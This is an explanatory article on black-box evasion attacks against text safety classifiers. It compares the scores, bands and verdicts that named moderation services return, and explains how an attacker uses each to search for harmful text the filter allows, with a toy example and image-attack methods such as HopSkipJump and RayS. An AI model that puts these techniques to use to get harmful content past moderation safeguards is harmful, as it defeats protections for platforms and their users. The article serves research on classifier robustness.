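# Hard labels and confidence scores as feedback for black-box attacks on text safety classifiers

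## What does a safety classifier reveal to the person who queries it?

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that predicts whether a text is harmful, so that a system can block it. A company may run one on the messages people send to a chatbot, on the chatbot's answers, or on reader comments on a news story. Some services return a probability for each kind of harm, while others return only a one-word label. The difference matters because someone trying to get a harmful text past the filter can use the reply to one attempt to plan the next.

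### From score to verdict

Developers typically build a safety classifier by training a neural network on texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, until it tends to give the harmful ones high numbers and the harmless ones low numbers. For a new text x, the network returns a confidence score s(x), a number usually between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. The system around the classifier then blocks the text if s(x) is above a threshold t and allows it otherwise. A comment that scores 0.62 is blocked at a threshold of 0.5 and allowed at 0.8. The hard label is this decision, allow or block, without the score.

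A low threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones. The classifier makes some mistakes at any threshold, even when no attacker is searching for them, because the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for its moderation model's scores, where 1.0 would mean they separate harmful from harmless texts perfectly. For text, this area ranges from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment. OpenAI measured these values on public data when it released the model in September 2024.

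Most services score several kinds of harm separately, giving each category c a score s_c(x) and possibly its own threshold t_c. The system blocks the text if any score passes its threshold. If all the thresholds are equal, the decision depends only on the largest score, and researchers often reduce a many-category classifier to that one number.

The decision boundary separates the inputs that the system allows from those it blocks. An evasion attack starts from a blocked text and looks for an allowed one that still carries the harmful meaning. The classifier's score or verdict helps the attacker find an allowed text but doesn't measure whether the meaning survived, so the attacker has to check that separately. A text that passes because it has become harmless is a failure for the attacker. Text has no guarantee of preserved meaning as simple as the one used for images. *Black-box Adversarial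 Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) requires that no pixel of the altered picture differ from the original by more than a small fixed amount, which more or less guarantees that a person still sees the same thing.

In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot see inside the model. A score-based attack, also called soft-label in papers on text, uses the confidence scores the model returns. A hard-label attack, which image researchers call decision-based or label-only, uses only the model's verdicts. Two measures of how well either attack works are the query budget, which is the number of inputs the attacker may submit, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a misclassified input within that budget.

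### Levels of access

Between a complete copy of the model and a one-word refusal lie several intermediate cases. Ilyas and colleagues defined some of them for image classifiers and attached a real service of the time to each. With one level added for text filters, the order from most to least revealing is:

- Full weights. The attacker has the model's internal numbers, can run it privately as often as they like, and can compute how a small change in the input would move the score. Researchers call this white-box access. Queries to the real service hardly matter any more.
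- All scores. The reply contains a number for every class or category. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image filter from the company Clarifai, which returned the probability that a picture was "not safe for work".
- A score for the top label only. Google Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service, came close to this in 2018: it returned scores for a handful of the likeliest labels, and the scores did not sum to one.
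- Severity bands or category flags. The reply places the text in a coarse class such as low, medium or high, or gives true or false for each kind of harm. This level is missing from the 2018 paper but common in cloud text filters.
- The bare verdict. Photo-tagging apps, the paper's example, attach labels to a picture and give no scores.

For a classifier with only two outcomes, the score for the top label reveals as much as both scores, since the probability of "safe" is one minus the probability of "harmful". When a service scores many categories and reports only the score for the worst one, the person querying it learns less than they would from the full set.

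Bands can reveal more than a verdict because four bands have three dividing lines between them, while a verdict has one. Suppose a system blocks both "medium" and "high". If a rewording moves a text from high to medium, the text stays blocked, and only a person who sees the band learns that the rewording helped.

### What named services return

OpenAI's moderation endpoint classifies text or images sent by a developer's program. OpenAI lists three main things in the reply: an overall flag for potentially harmful content, a true-or-false flag for each of 13 categories from harassment to graphic violence, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The overall flag is true if any category is flagged. A developer can also get these scores for both the prompt and the response when requesting a generated answer.

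OpenAI does not publish the thresholds, and Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) note in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* that the service converts scores to flags internally. Callers can still narrow down a threshold because they receive the score and flag together. If each category has a fixed threshold, it must lie between the highest unflagged score and the lowest flagged score. OpenAI's threshold may also matter less than the one a developer chooses, since OpenAI asks developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. It warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. Saglam and Kalogerias used a cut-off of 0.1, on the grounds that developers had found scores above that level worth acting on.

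Their experiment also gives some idea of what an outsider can do with the scores. They took the highest of the 13 scores as a single measure of harm and altered a language model's numerical input, step by step, in whatever direction lowered that measure. They did this to make the model's answers safer, not to disguise harmful ones. Most answers that the endpoint had flagged became safe within about two steps, though each step required scoring several samples. This is weak evidence about evasion, because the harm was actually removed, but it does show that the returned scores can guide an automatic search without access to the endpoint's internals.

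Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, returns scores and leaves the caller to decide how to classify the text. Its main attribute is toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. Other attributes include insult, threat and identity attack. By default the scores are probabilities, and according to Google's API reference, a caller can choose to omit those below a given value. The software that calls the API sets the threshold. For example, the Coral Project's documentation describes a Perspective plugin for its comment system, Talk, that warns users and rejects comments scoring above a limit, which is 0.8 unless the publisher changes it. Researchers have used Perspective for years as a standard measure of toxicity, but Jigsaw is shutting it down. According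 to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw accepted new usage requests only until February 2026 and will run the service until 31 December 2026, without helping users migrate.

According to *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, Microsoft's filter for the models it hosts on Azure covers four categories: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. For each category, it returns a severity level of safe, low, medium or high, and a true-or-false field for whether the filter acted. For prompt attacks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its rules, it reports only whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the text. Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft publishes its default blocking threshold, which is medium and above.

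A separate Microsoft product, Azure AI Content Safety, uses a finer scale. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes severities from 0 to 7 for text, and the caller can choose to have neighbouring levels merged into 0, 2, 4 and 6. These numbers measure how serious the consequences of showing the text would be, so an unmistakably hateful text can still have a low severity. An attacker can't read a 4 as a probability but can still learn from a drop from 4 to 2.

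Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has moved towards finer feedback. Its older filter, part of Bedrock Guardrails, sorts each text into one of four confidence levels for each of six categories. *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains how the deployer's chosen filter strength turns those levels into verdicts. Low strength blocks only texts classed as harmful with high confidence, medium strength adds those of medium confidence, and high strength blocks everything down to low confidence. A "high" filter therefore has the lowest threshold. In June 2026, AWS released an interface that returns numbers (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). Its content filter gives a severity score between 0.0 and 1.0 for each category the caller asks about, and the caller chooses the threshold (*Example configurations,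 results, and scores*). The interface blocks nothing by itself. AWS built it for agents, AI systems that work through many steps in a loop, where a developer may want to retry or log a step as well as block it. These are reasonable uses, so telling every service to return less information would have a drawback.

Llama Guard (Inan et al., 2023) is an open guard model from Meta, a language model with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on labelled prompts and responses. It receives a list of harm categories and a conversation, and generates the word "safe" or "unsafe", followed in the unsafe case by the categories the text violates. That first word is a hard label. It is also a single token, the unit in which a language model writes, and the model chooses tokens by probability, so someone who can read the token's probability also gets a confidence score from the same run.

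Meta published Llama Guard's weights, so in principle anyone has full access to the model. But the category list and its guidelines are part of the model's input, and a deployer can rewrite them or train the model further, so the public copy may not behave exactly like the classifier in a given product.

### The deployer and the end user

The replies described so far go to the deployer, the company or developer whose program calls the classifier. The end user, who types into the finished product, sees only what the deployer passes on, which is often very little. When Bedrock Guardrails blocks a text, it substitutes a prepared message, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The reasons go into a trace, a diagnostic record that the deployer can switch on. The business-software company Infor builds on the same filter, and the sample reply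 in its *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* reads "Blocked due to policy violation." with no category or confidence level. WSO2, whose gateway software sits between applications and AI models, lets the deployer choose whether to pass on the details through a setting named "Show Guardrail Assessment", which is set to false in its example.

An end user may not be able to tell whether a classifier blocked their message, because a chatbot can also decline a request on its own, and the two look much the same from outside. Some deployers deliberately tell users more. Jigsaw suggests that publishers use the Perspective score to give commenters feedback, which is a sensible way to improve a discussion but also gives commenters a higher level of access to the classifier.

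The same person can also be both an app user and a developer. OpenAI's endpoint is free within rate limits, so someone who gets only refusals from an app, and correctly guesses that it uses that endpoint, may be able to get scores as a developer. The guess could be wrong, and the app may set its own threshold or add other checks, so the scores don't give full access to the app's decisions. Still, what a service returns can differ from what an attacker can see, and studies of attacks usually assume one level of access. Even when no scores are available, an attacker may be able to estimate them from verdicts.

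### Counting the cost in queries

Queries are the natural unit for comparing these levels, since each one has some drawback for the attacker. Ilyas and colleagues reported that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so a million queries came to about $2,400. A free endpoint removes that cost, but rate limits remain. Each blocked attempt may also count against the account that sent it, as OpenAI suggests that developers use its classifier's results to intervene with accounts that submit flagged content.

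The 2018 paper gives a first idea of how much the levels can differ. Its attack had to make an image classifier output one particular wrong label.

| What the attacker saw | Attack success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The attack needed about four times as many queries when the classifier returned only the top score instead of all scores, and roughly 50 times more again when it returned only labels. At Clarifai's price, the median attack would cost around $22 with all scores and around $6,500 with labels alone. The label-only result comes from one early method tested on 100 images, while the other results come from 1,000 images.

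It's unclear how much of this carries over to text safety classifiers. The attacker only needs the classifier to output "allow", which is easier than getting a chosen label out of a thousand. But words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, and the edited text has to keep its meaning. How many queries does an attacker need at each level of access to get harmful text past such a classifier?

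## Why does a score help the search more than a verdict?

A score helps because it can change while the text stays blocked, as a severity band can, but in much finer steps. Suppose one rewording lowers a blocked message's score from 0.97 to 0.91 and the next raises it again. The attacker can keep the first edit and undo the second, whereas someone who gets only verdicts sees "blocked" all three times and can't tell which edit helped.

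The main difficulty for a hard-label attack is that every text well inside the blocked region gets the same verdict, so the attacker can't tell which edits bring a text closer to being allowed. The verdict changes only when an edit moves the text across the decision boundary. An attacker who sees only verdicts therefore has to find the boundary first and then stay near it, because queries elsewhere return an answer the attacker could have guessed.

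A score is no more useful than a verdict when rounding hides small changes in it. Classifiers usually compute a number with no upper limit and then map it to the range from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, which flattens near the top. There, a real improvement may shift the score only from 0.9999 to 0.9998, and a service that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 both times.

### How much one reply can tell

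Information theory measures the content of a reply in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A verdict has only two values, so it carries at most one bit, and k verdicts can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities. It carries less when the attacker can predict it. If the chance of "blocked" is p, the average content is

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

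The average information an attacker gains from a safe-or-unsafe verdict depends on p, the probability the attacker assigns to one of the two outcomes before the query. It is 1 bit when p is 0.5 but only about 0.08 bits when p is 0.99, so it would take about twelve queries at p = 0.99 to learn as much as one query at p = 0.5 can reveal.

Binary search gets nearly one bit from each query, the most a verdict can provide. The attacker needs one allowed input, one blocked input and a way to blend them, as with two pictures. They submit the midpoint, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. After k verdicts, the remaining interval is 2^−k of its original length, so finding the boundary to a relative precision η takes about log2(1/η) verdicts. For a precision of 0.001, the attacker needs about ten verdicts to learn one number, the boundary's position between the two inputs.

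Blocked queries can count against the attacker's account, so *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) measures the bits an attacker learns per blocked query. The classifier blocks about half the queries in a binary search, so the attacker learns about two bits for each blocked query. The attacker could instead start at the allowed end of the search range and take small steps towards the blocked end until the first block. At a precision of 0.001, this takes up to 1,000 queries and gives ten bits, with only one query blocked. A coarse pass followed by a fine one takes at most about 63 queries, two of them blocked. The limit of one bit per query applies to all queries, so an attacker who can send many allowed queries can learn more than one bit per blocked query.

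A score can give the search more information per query than a verdict. A score with two decimals has 101 possible values and so carries at most 6.7 bits, while a severity scale with four bands carries at most two. These are upper limits, and the useful part of a score can be much smaller. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) notes that an exact real number can encode unboundedly many bits, but proves that a search using exact values can still need many queries. The proof concerns convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, with d variables and a limited slope. For the worst of these functions, an algorithm that sees only exact values needs on the order of d²/log d queries to get within a small constant times 1/√d of the minimum. If it also sees the slope, which white-box access provides, about d queries are enough. According to the paper,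 an AI model found the proof, which Kerger then checked by hand and verified formally in the proof language Lean. So in the worst case, an attacker who sees only scores still needs many more queries than one who has the weights.

### An example with eight words

A toy classifier gives each word a hidden weight, adds up the weights and blocks the message when the total reaches 3.2. The attacker can replace any word with a neutral one of weight zero, but each replacement loses some of the meaning, so the attacker wants to replace as few as possible. The attacker's message has eight words and a total weight of 6.0.

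| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weight | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total if only this word is neutral | 5.6 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

An attacker who sees the total as well as the verdict first submits the original message, then the eight versions with one word replaced. Each drop in the total equals the weight of the missing word, so nine queries recover every weight. All eight versions are blocked, so replacing one word is not enough. The tenth query replaces the two heaviest words, 2 and 6. The total falls to 2.5 and the message passes.

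Returning a confidence score instead of the total makes little difference. With a standard S-shaped curve centred on the threshold, the original message scores 0.943, the version without word 2 scores 0.690, and the version without word 3 scores 0.937. An attacker who knows the curve can convert these scores back into totals. Rounding them to two decimals would hide the effect of removing word 3, but not the effect of removing any word worth replacing.

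An attacker who submits the same nine messages but sees only verdicts gets "blocked" nine times. These replies rule out a one-word solution but give no clue about which pair to try. With eight words, the attacker could guess, since there are only 28 pairs and two of them work (words 2 and 6, or 2 and 4). Guessing doesn't scale, because a 100-word message has about 10^30 possible combinations of replacements.

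A better plan is to start with a message of eight neutral words that passes. The attacker restores original words from the left and uses binary search to find where the verdict changes. With four words restored the total is 3.4, which is blocked. With two it is 2.4 and with three it is 2.5, both allowed. The attacker has now found the boundary in three queries, and tries restoring each of the five remaining neutral words, using one query per word. Words 5 and 7 fit under the threshold, but words 4, 6 and 8 each trigger a block and stay neutral. The final message passes with three words replaced.

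This leaves three words replaced, one more than necessary, and the outcome depends partly on luck. If the attacker had restored words from the right, the same procedure would have ended with only words 2 and 4 replaced. To improve a poor result, the attacker can try swaps, each of which restores two words and neutralises a different one. The seventh swap in order restores words 4 and 8, neutralises word 2 and passes, which gives the same two-word solution that the scores gave.

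In this example, severity bands help the attacker almost as much as scores do. Suppose the service reports "high" for scores of 4.8 and above and "medium" for scores from 3.2 up to 4.8, and blocks both. Replacing word 2 or word 6 moves the message from high to medium, and no other single replacement does, so the attacker knows to try replacing both. This depends on where the boundary between the bands falls. If it were at 4.2, only replacing word 2 would change the band.

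| What the attacker sees | Starting message | Queries | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total and verdict | Original | 10 | 2 |
| Severity band | Original | 10 | 2 |
| Verdict | Original | 9 | No solution found |
| Verdict | Neutral, one pass | 10 | 3 |
| Verdict | Neutral, then swaps | 17 | 2 |

These counts include the queries that confirm the verdicts on the starting messages. In this small case, the verdict-only search needs no more queries than the score-based search if the attacker accepts a result that loses more of the meaning. It also needs an allowed message to start from. The pattern holds for longer messages of this kind. With n words, the score-based search takes n + 2 queries, and one pass with verdicts takes at most about n + log2 n + 2. However, the score-based search finds the fewest possible replacements, while the verdict-only search needs extra queries to get close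 to that number.

### What verdicts alone can achieve

The swapping step comes from *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), the founding paper on this problem. Lowd and Meek asked how many verdicts a spammer needs to disguise an email while keeping the total change to its features close to the minimum. They assumed a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features as the toy example does, and an attacker who starts with one blocked message and one allowed message.

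If the features are continuous, the attacker can find the weights from verdicts. They change the blocked message into the allowed one feature by feature until the verdict flips, then use binary search to find a point just on the allowed side of the boundary. From there, they measure how far each of the other features can move before the verdict changes and calculate its weight from that distance. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. With exact scores, finding the same weights would take one query per feature plus one for the starting message, so for this kind of classifier the main benefit of scores is avoiding the binary searches.

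Words are harder because each is either present or absent, so the attacker can't increase one gradually until the verdict changes. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. In the toy example, word 3 weighs only 0.1, so it matters only when the other words add up to at least 3.1 but less than 3.2. Words 2, 4 and 7 add up to 3.1, but finding such a combination is a version of the subset-sum problem, which involves picking numbers that add up to a given total. The attacker doesn't need to solve it, though. If every word change counts equally, removing unnecessary changes and replacing pairs of changes with single ones leads to a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, in a polynomial number of queries.

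Lowd and Meek also tested this method on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. Their simulated attacker added and removed words from a fixed list and saw only whether the filter blocked each email. With lists of 1,000 words, the median run took 9,000 to 25,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list. With 23,000 words, the medians were 119,000 and 261,000 queries. More than half of the disguised emails had at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and none had more than 50% more. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the verdict, 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other.

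If the same filters had returned their raw totals, an attacker could have learned every weight on the list with one query per word. That would take about 1,000 queries instead of 9,000 to 25,000, or 23,000 instead of 119,000 to 261,000, which is roughly 5 to 25 times fewer. Nobody measured this saving, and the estimate is probably too high because Lowd and Meek designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries.

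*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result from linear classifiers to any classifier whose blocked or allowed region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. When the blocked region is convex, the attacker picks a distance C and tests every input made by raising or lowering one feature of the original by C. If all these inputs are blocked, convexity guarantees that every input within a total change of C is blocked too. If one is allowed, the attacker has an evading input at distance C. Binary search on C then narrows down the smallest change that evades the classifier. With 1,000 features, and initial estimates of that change that differ by a factor of 16, getting within 10% of the minimum takes five rounds and at most 10,000 verdicts. No method can guarantee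 this with fewer than 1,000 verdicts.

The guarantee depends heavily on how one measures the change. Nelson and colleagues show that if the measure is straight-line distance instead of the sum of the changes to each feature, and the blocked region is convex, the number of verdicts needed grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case. By their formula, finding a change at most twice the smallest that works takes at least 1.3 million verdicts with 100 features and over two trillion with 200. If the allowed region is the convex one, their method for the sum of changes uses a number of verdicts that grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features, or about ten billion for 100 features.

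An attacker can get past a classifier's boundary without mapping it. The search that Nelson and colleagues describe leaves the classifier unknown over most of its range, even where mapping it in full would take exponentially many queries. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020), by contrast, treats approximate knowledge of the boundary as a prerequisite, and proves that the attacker needs many queries if the classifier could have many quite different boundaries. However, the attacker in this proof has to find one small change that makes the classifier err on a sizeable share of all inputs. Someone with a single text to get through needs much less.

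For classifiers outside these families, the attacker may have no good strategy. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that allows only two inputs, one the attacker already has and a better one. With verdicts, the attacker can find the better one only by a lucky guess or by trying exponentially many inputs. A score would help only if it changed gradually as inputs got closer to the better one.

### Comparing two inputs

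Much of a score's value may come from the ordering it gives rather than its exact digits. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, illustrate this with two inputs whose hidden values are 10 and 1,000. Both are positive, so they get the same label, but a comparison also reveals that the second is more clearly positive. In the toy example, the versions without word 2 and without word 3 have totals of 4.0 and 5.9. Both are blocked, but comparing them shows that dropping word 2 lowers the total more. Scores provide such comparisons without further queries, so scoring nine messages allows all 36 pairs to be compared.

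Kane and colleagues calculated how many queries it takes to learn a linear classifier's label for every possible input. With N yes-or-no features, there are 2^N inputs, and a learner that sees only labels may have to query all of them. If it can also make comparisons, about N² queries are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 features, that is a few hundred queries times a logarithmic factor, instead of about a million. The result requires either inputs of limited precision or a clear gap between the two classes. With unrestricted points in three or more dimensions, there are cases where comparisons don't help.

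*The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that comparisons give the exponential gain only when the learner also chooses the queries, and give no improvement on randomly drawn examples. An attacker with scores can both compare texts and choose which ones to submit. Still, learning every label is a much bigger task than finding one allowed text, so these numbers overstate how many queries comparisons would save in an attack.

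*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) compares two ways of searching for the minimum of a function of n variables. In one, each query returns the function's value plus random noise. In the other, it returns only which of two points has the lower value, and this may be wrong, especially when the values are close. In both cases the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of queries, so halving the error takes four times as many queries. The paper's algorithm uses only comparisons. It picks a direction at random, finds the lowest point along it by a kind of binary search, and repeats from there, making the same comparison several times when the results are unreliable.

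If a score is noisy, its numerical values may be little more useful than their order. But the theorem's upper and lower bounds on the error differ by a factor of n, the number of variables. At this rate, that amounts to a factor of n² in queries, so the theorem doesn't settle how the two kinds of reply compare when there are many variables. A comparison also differs from a verdict, because a service that returns only "allow" or "block" doesn't show which of two blocked texts is worse.

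Near the boundary, though, an attacker can use a single verdict to compare two distances. Debenedetti and colleagues describe how hard-label attacks on image classifiers do this. The attacker first uses binary search to find the distance from the original picture to the boundary in one direction. Then they submit a picture at the same distance in a slightly different direction. If it passes, the boundary is closer that way. Many such comparisons let the attacker estimate which change of direction shortens the distance. Some attacks instead measure the full distance in each new direction, which gives a more precise estimate but takes around ten verdicts each time at a precision of 0.001. Both methods work only once the attacker has reached the boundary.

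### Where text breaks the assumptions

Most of these theorems assume the attacker can query any point in the feature space. Nelson and colleagues point out that real queries have to be actual objects, such as emails, and that constructing an email with chosen feature values is generally difficult. Text has no midpoint between a harmful message and a harmless one. In the toy example, restoring words from left to right gave the binary search a path, but a half-restored sentence may be gibberish, and the point where the path crosses the boundary depends on the order in which the words are restored.

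Modern classifiers also break the assumption of fixed weights. A neural network reads the whole text, so a word's effect depends on its neighbours, and replacing one word can change the weight of the rest. An attacker with scores can't simply add up eight separate drops and has to measure again after each change, but still gets a usable signal from most replies. An attacker with only verdicts loses more because, without convexity, a block is conclusive only for the text submitted, so the attacker can no longer rule out whole regions at once.

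The theorems also measure the damage to a message by adding up changes to its features. This works reasonably well when a spammer adds a few harmless words, but badly for a paraphrase, which may change every word and keep the meaning. By this measure, a paraphrase would be among the most damaging options, so an attacker who can write good paraphrases isn't bound by the trade-off in the toy example.

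Lowd and Meek, and Nelson and colleagues, also assume that the classifier stays fixed and always gives the same answer to the same input. Both papers leave open how well their methods would work against a filter that changes during the attack or sometimes answers at random.

These violations weaken the attacker's guarantees more than they weaken the lower bounds. A method that provably works on every linear classifier may fail on a neural network. But if some linear classifiers take a certain number of queries to attack, then the hardest classifier in any wider class that contains them takes at least as many, given the same inputs and measure of cost. The bound describes only that hardest classifier, and the one a company runs may be much easier to get past. The theory is easier to test on images than on text, because images can change in small steps.

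## How much do scores save in attacks on image classifiers?

Researchers usually run these tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes such as "dam" and "jellyfish". The attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and makes small changes to its pixels until the network mislabels it. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

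In the 2018 experiment described earlier, Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted attacks, and the median attack took 11,550 queries with all scores and 2.7 million with only labels. They drew each target label at random and allowed no pixel to change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital picture. Both kinds of attack have improved since, so these numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Much of the 2.7 million comes from the method rather than the missing scores.

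With scores, the attack works by climbing. The attacker adds small random patterns to the picture, reads the target label's score for each version, and averages the patterns, giving more weight to those with higher scores:

g = 1/(σn) · Σ P(x + σu_i) u_i

Here x is the current picture, u_i is a random pattern, σ sets the pattern's strength, P is the returned score for the target label, and n is the number of queries per estimate. The patterns come in opposite pairs, so each pair shows which of two opposite changes raises the score more. The result g points roughly in the direction that raises the score fastest. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in that direction and repeats. Each estimate took 50 queries, so the median attack with all scores made 231 steps. Measuring the slope separately for every pixel value would have taken 536,406 queries per step.

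An attacker who gets only the top label's score can't start from the original photograph, because the target label isn't on top and its score isn't returned. Instead, they start from a picture that belongs to the target class and blend the original photograph into it while keeping the target label on top. This extra step is why the attack needed about four times as many queries as the one with all scores. It isn't needed when the classifier has only two outcomes.

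### A substitute score made from labels

Without any scores, Ilyas and colleagues made one by measuring how firmly a label holds. The attacker takes a picture that currently gets the target label, adds faint random noise to make 50 copies, and submits them all. If 45 copies keep the label, the picture probably lies further inside the target region than one for which only 28 do. As a formula, the substitute score is

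Ŝ(x) = (1/m) · Σ R(x + μδ_i)

where m is the number of noisy copies, δ_i is the noise in copy i, and μ limits how far the noise can move any pixel (0.001, a fiftieth of the change the whole attack may make). R rates the reply for one copy. If the service returns a ranked list of k labels, R is k minus the target label's rank, so a higher place earns more. If it returns only one label, Ŝ amounts to the share of copies that keep the target label. The attacker then uses Ŝ wherever the earlier formula had P.

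This works, but each substitute score takes 50 verdicts, so each estimate of the direction takes 2,500 queries instead of 50. That 50-fold increase accounts for nearly all of the 54-fold difference between the top-score median and the label-only median. As with single verdicts, the attacker learns almost nothing from substitute scores away from the decision boundary, because all 50 copies keep the label.

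Fewer queries save time as well as money. In 2019 Google's image-labelling service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, so 2.7 million queries would take 25 hours and 11,550 would take under seven minutes.

### Following the boundary

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2018, does not use a substitute score. It starts from a picture that already has a wrong label, such as the original photograph with heavy noise added. At each step the attacker makes a random change that brings the picture closer to the original, submits the result, and keeps the change only if the label is still wrong. The picture moves along the boundary between the right and wrong labels as it gets closer to the original.

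Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) pointed out in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that this procedure wastes queries, because the attacker ignores rejected changes even though they also give information about where the boundary lies. Their attack uses every verdict. Each round begins with a binary search between the current picture and the original to find a point at the boundary. The attacker then estimates which direction leads most directly away from the correctly labelled side and steps that way, halving the step until the label stays wrong. The next binary search starts from this new point and usually ends closer to the original.

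The estimate of the direction is

g = 1/(B − 1) · Σ [φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄] u_b

- x is the current picture, which lies at or very near the boundary.
- u_b is a random direction of length one. The attacker draws B of them and spends one query on each.
- δ is the distance moved in each direction. It has to be small enough for the boundary to look flat at that scale. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a picture exactly on the boundary, the average estimate points the right way as δ shrinks to zero. They make δ smaller for larger pictures.
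- φ is the verdict, +1 if the label is the one the attacker wants and −1 if it isn't. Directions with a +1 pull the estimate towards themselves, and directions with a −1 push it away.
- φ̄ is the average of the B verdicts. Subtracting it corrects for a picture that isn't quite on the boundary, which gets more of one verdict than the other.
- 1/(B − 1) turns the sum into an average. A larger B makes the estimate less noisy.

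Suppose 70 of 100 verdicts are +1 and 30 are −1. Subtracting the average, 0.4, gives each +1 a weight of 0.6 and each −1 a weight of −1.4. The rarer verdict gets more weight, as it should, because it was less predictable. If all 100 verdicts agree, every weight is zero, so the estimate is zero too.

This method is nearly the same as the score-based climb, but it uses a verdict in place of the score. It needs fewer queries than the substitute score, mainly because each random direction takes one verdict instead of 50. But the verdicts have to come from the boundary, so the attacker must return there every round. The first round uses 100 directions and later rounds use more, so 1,000 queries are enough for only about five rounds. A safety classifier would block about half of the queries used for these estimates.

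Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks against a standard network, ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the median distortion, measured as the largest change to any pixel, after a given number of queries.

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| Untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
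| Targeted | Boundary Attack | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
| Targeted | HopSkipJump | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

HopSkipJump needs far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack to reach the same distortion. In targeted attacks, it got as close to the original image in 1,000 queries as the Boundary Attack did in 20,000. In untargeted attacks, the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach a distortion of 0.030, which HopSkipJump reached somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Whether the attack is targeted matters about as much as which attack is used. Targeted HopSkipJump was still at 0.091 after 20,000 queries, further from the original than untargeted HopSkipJump was after 1,000.

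HopSkipJump can also send most of its queries in batches, whereas the Boundary Attack has to wait for each reply before choosing its next step. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) reports an average running time of 25 seconds on ImageNet for its hard-label attack, DACES, compared with 75 to 300 seconds for three others.

### Searching a fixed set of directions

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) does not estimate slopes. When distortion is measured by the largest change to any pixel, changing every pixel by the full amount adds no more distortion than changing one. RayS therefore considers only directions in which every pixel value moves by the same amount, either up or down. Earlier work had found that attacks with full access to the network mostly produced changes of this kind.

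A picture with d pixel values has 2^d of these directions, which is still far too many to try them all. RayS starts with every value moving up, then tries reversing the whole picture, each half, each quarter and so on. It keeps a reversal if the boundary is closer in the new direction. Going down to blocks of 1/256 of the picture means trying 511 reversals.

Attackers can reject most new directions with a single query, using the comparison of distances described in the previous section. They try each new direction at the shortest distance found so far and drop it if the network still gives the correct label. Only a direction that shortens this distance needs a binary search, which takes about ten more queries. By contrast, HopSkipJump needs at least 100 queries before it can move.

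Attacks that use only hard labels can occasionally do better than attacks with full access to the network. On several networks whose defences seemed to work against PGD, the most popular white-box attack, the hard-label attack RayS cut the measured accuracy by as much as a further 28%. PGD follows the network's gradients, which a defence can make misleading without moving the decision boundary much, while RayS does not use gradients.

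### Score-based attacks improved too

The Square Attack, from the same year as RayS, changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change if the score moves toward a misclassification. Like RayS, it looks for solutions where pixels have changed by the full permitted amount, and it doesn't estimate gradients. However, it receives confidence scores for each query, while RayS receives only the predicted label.

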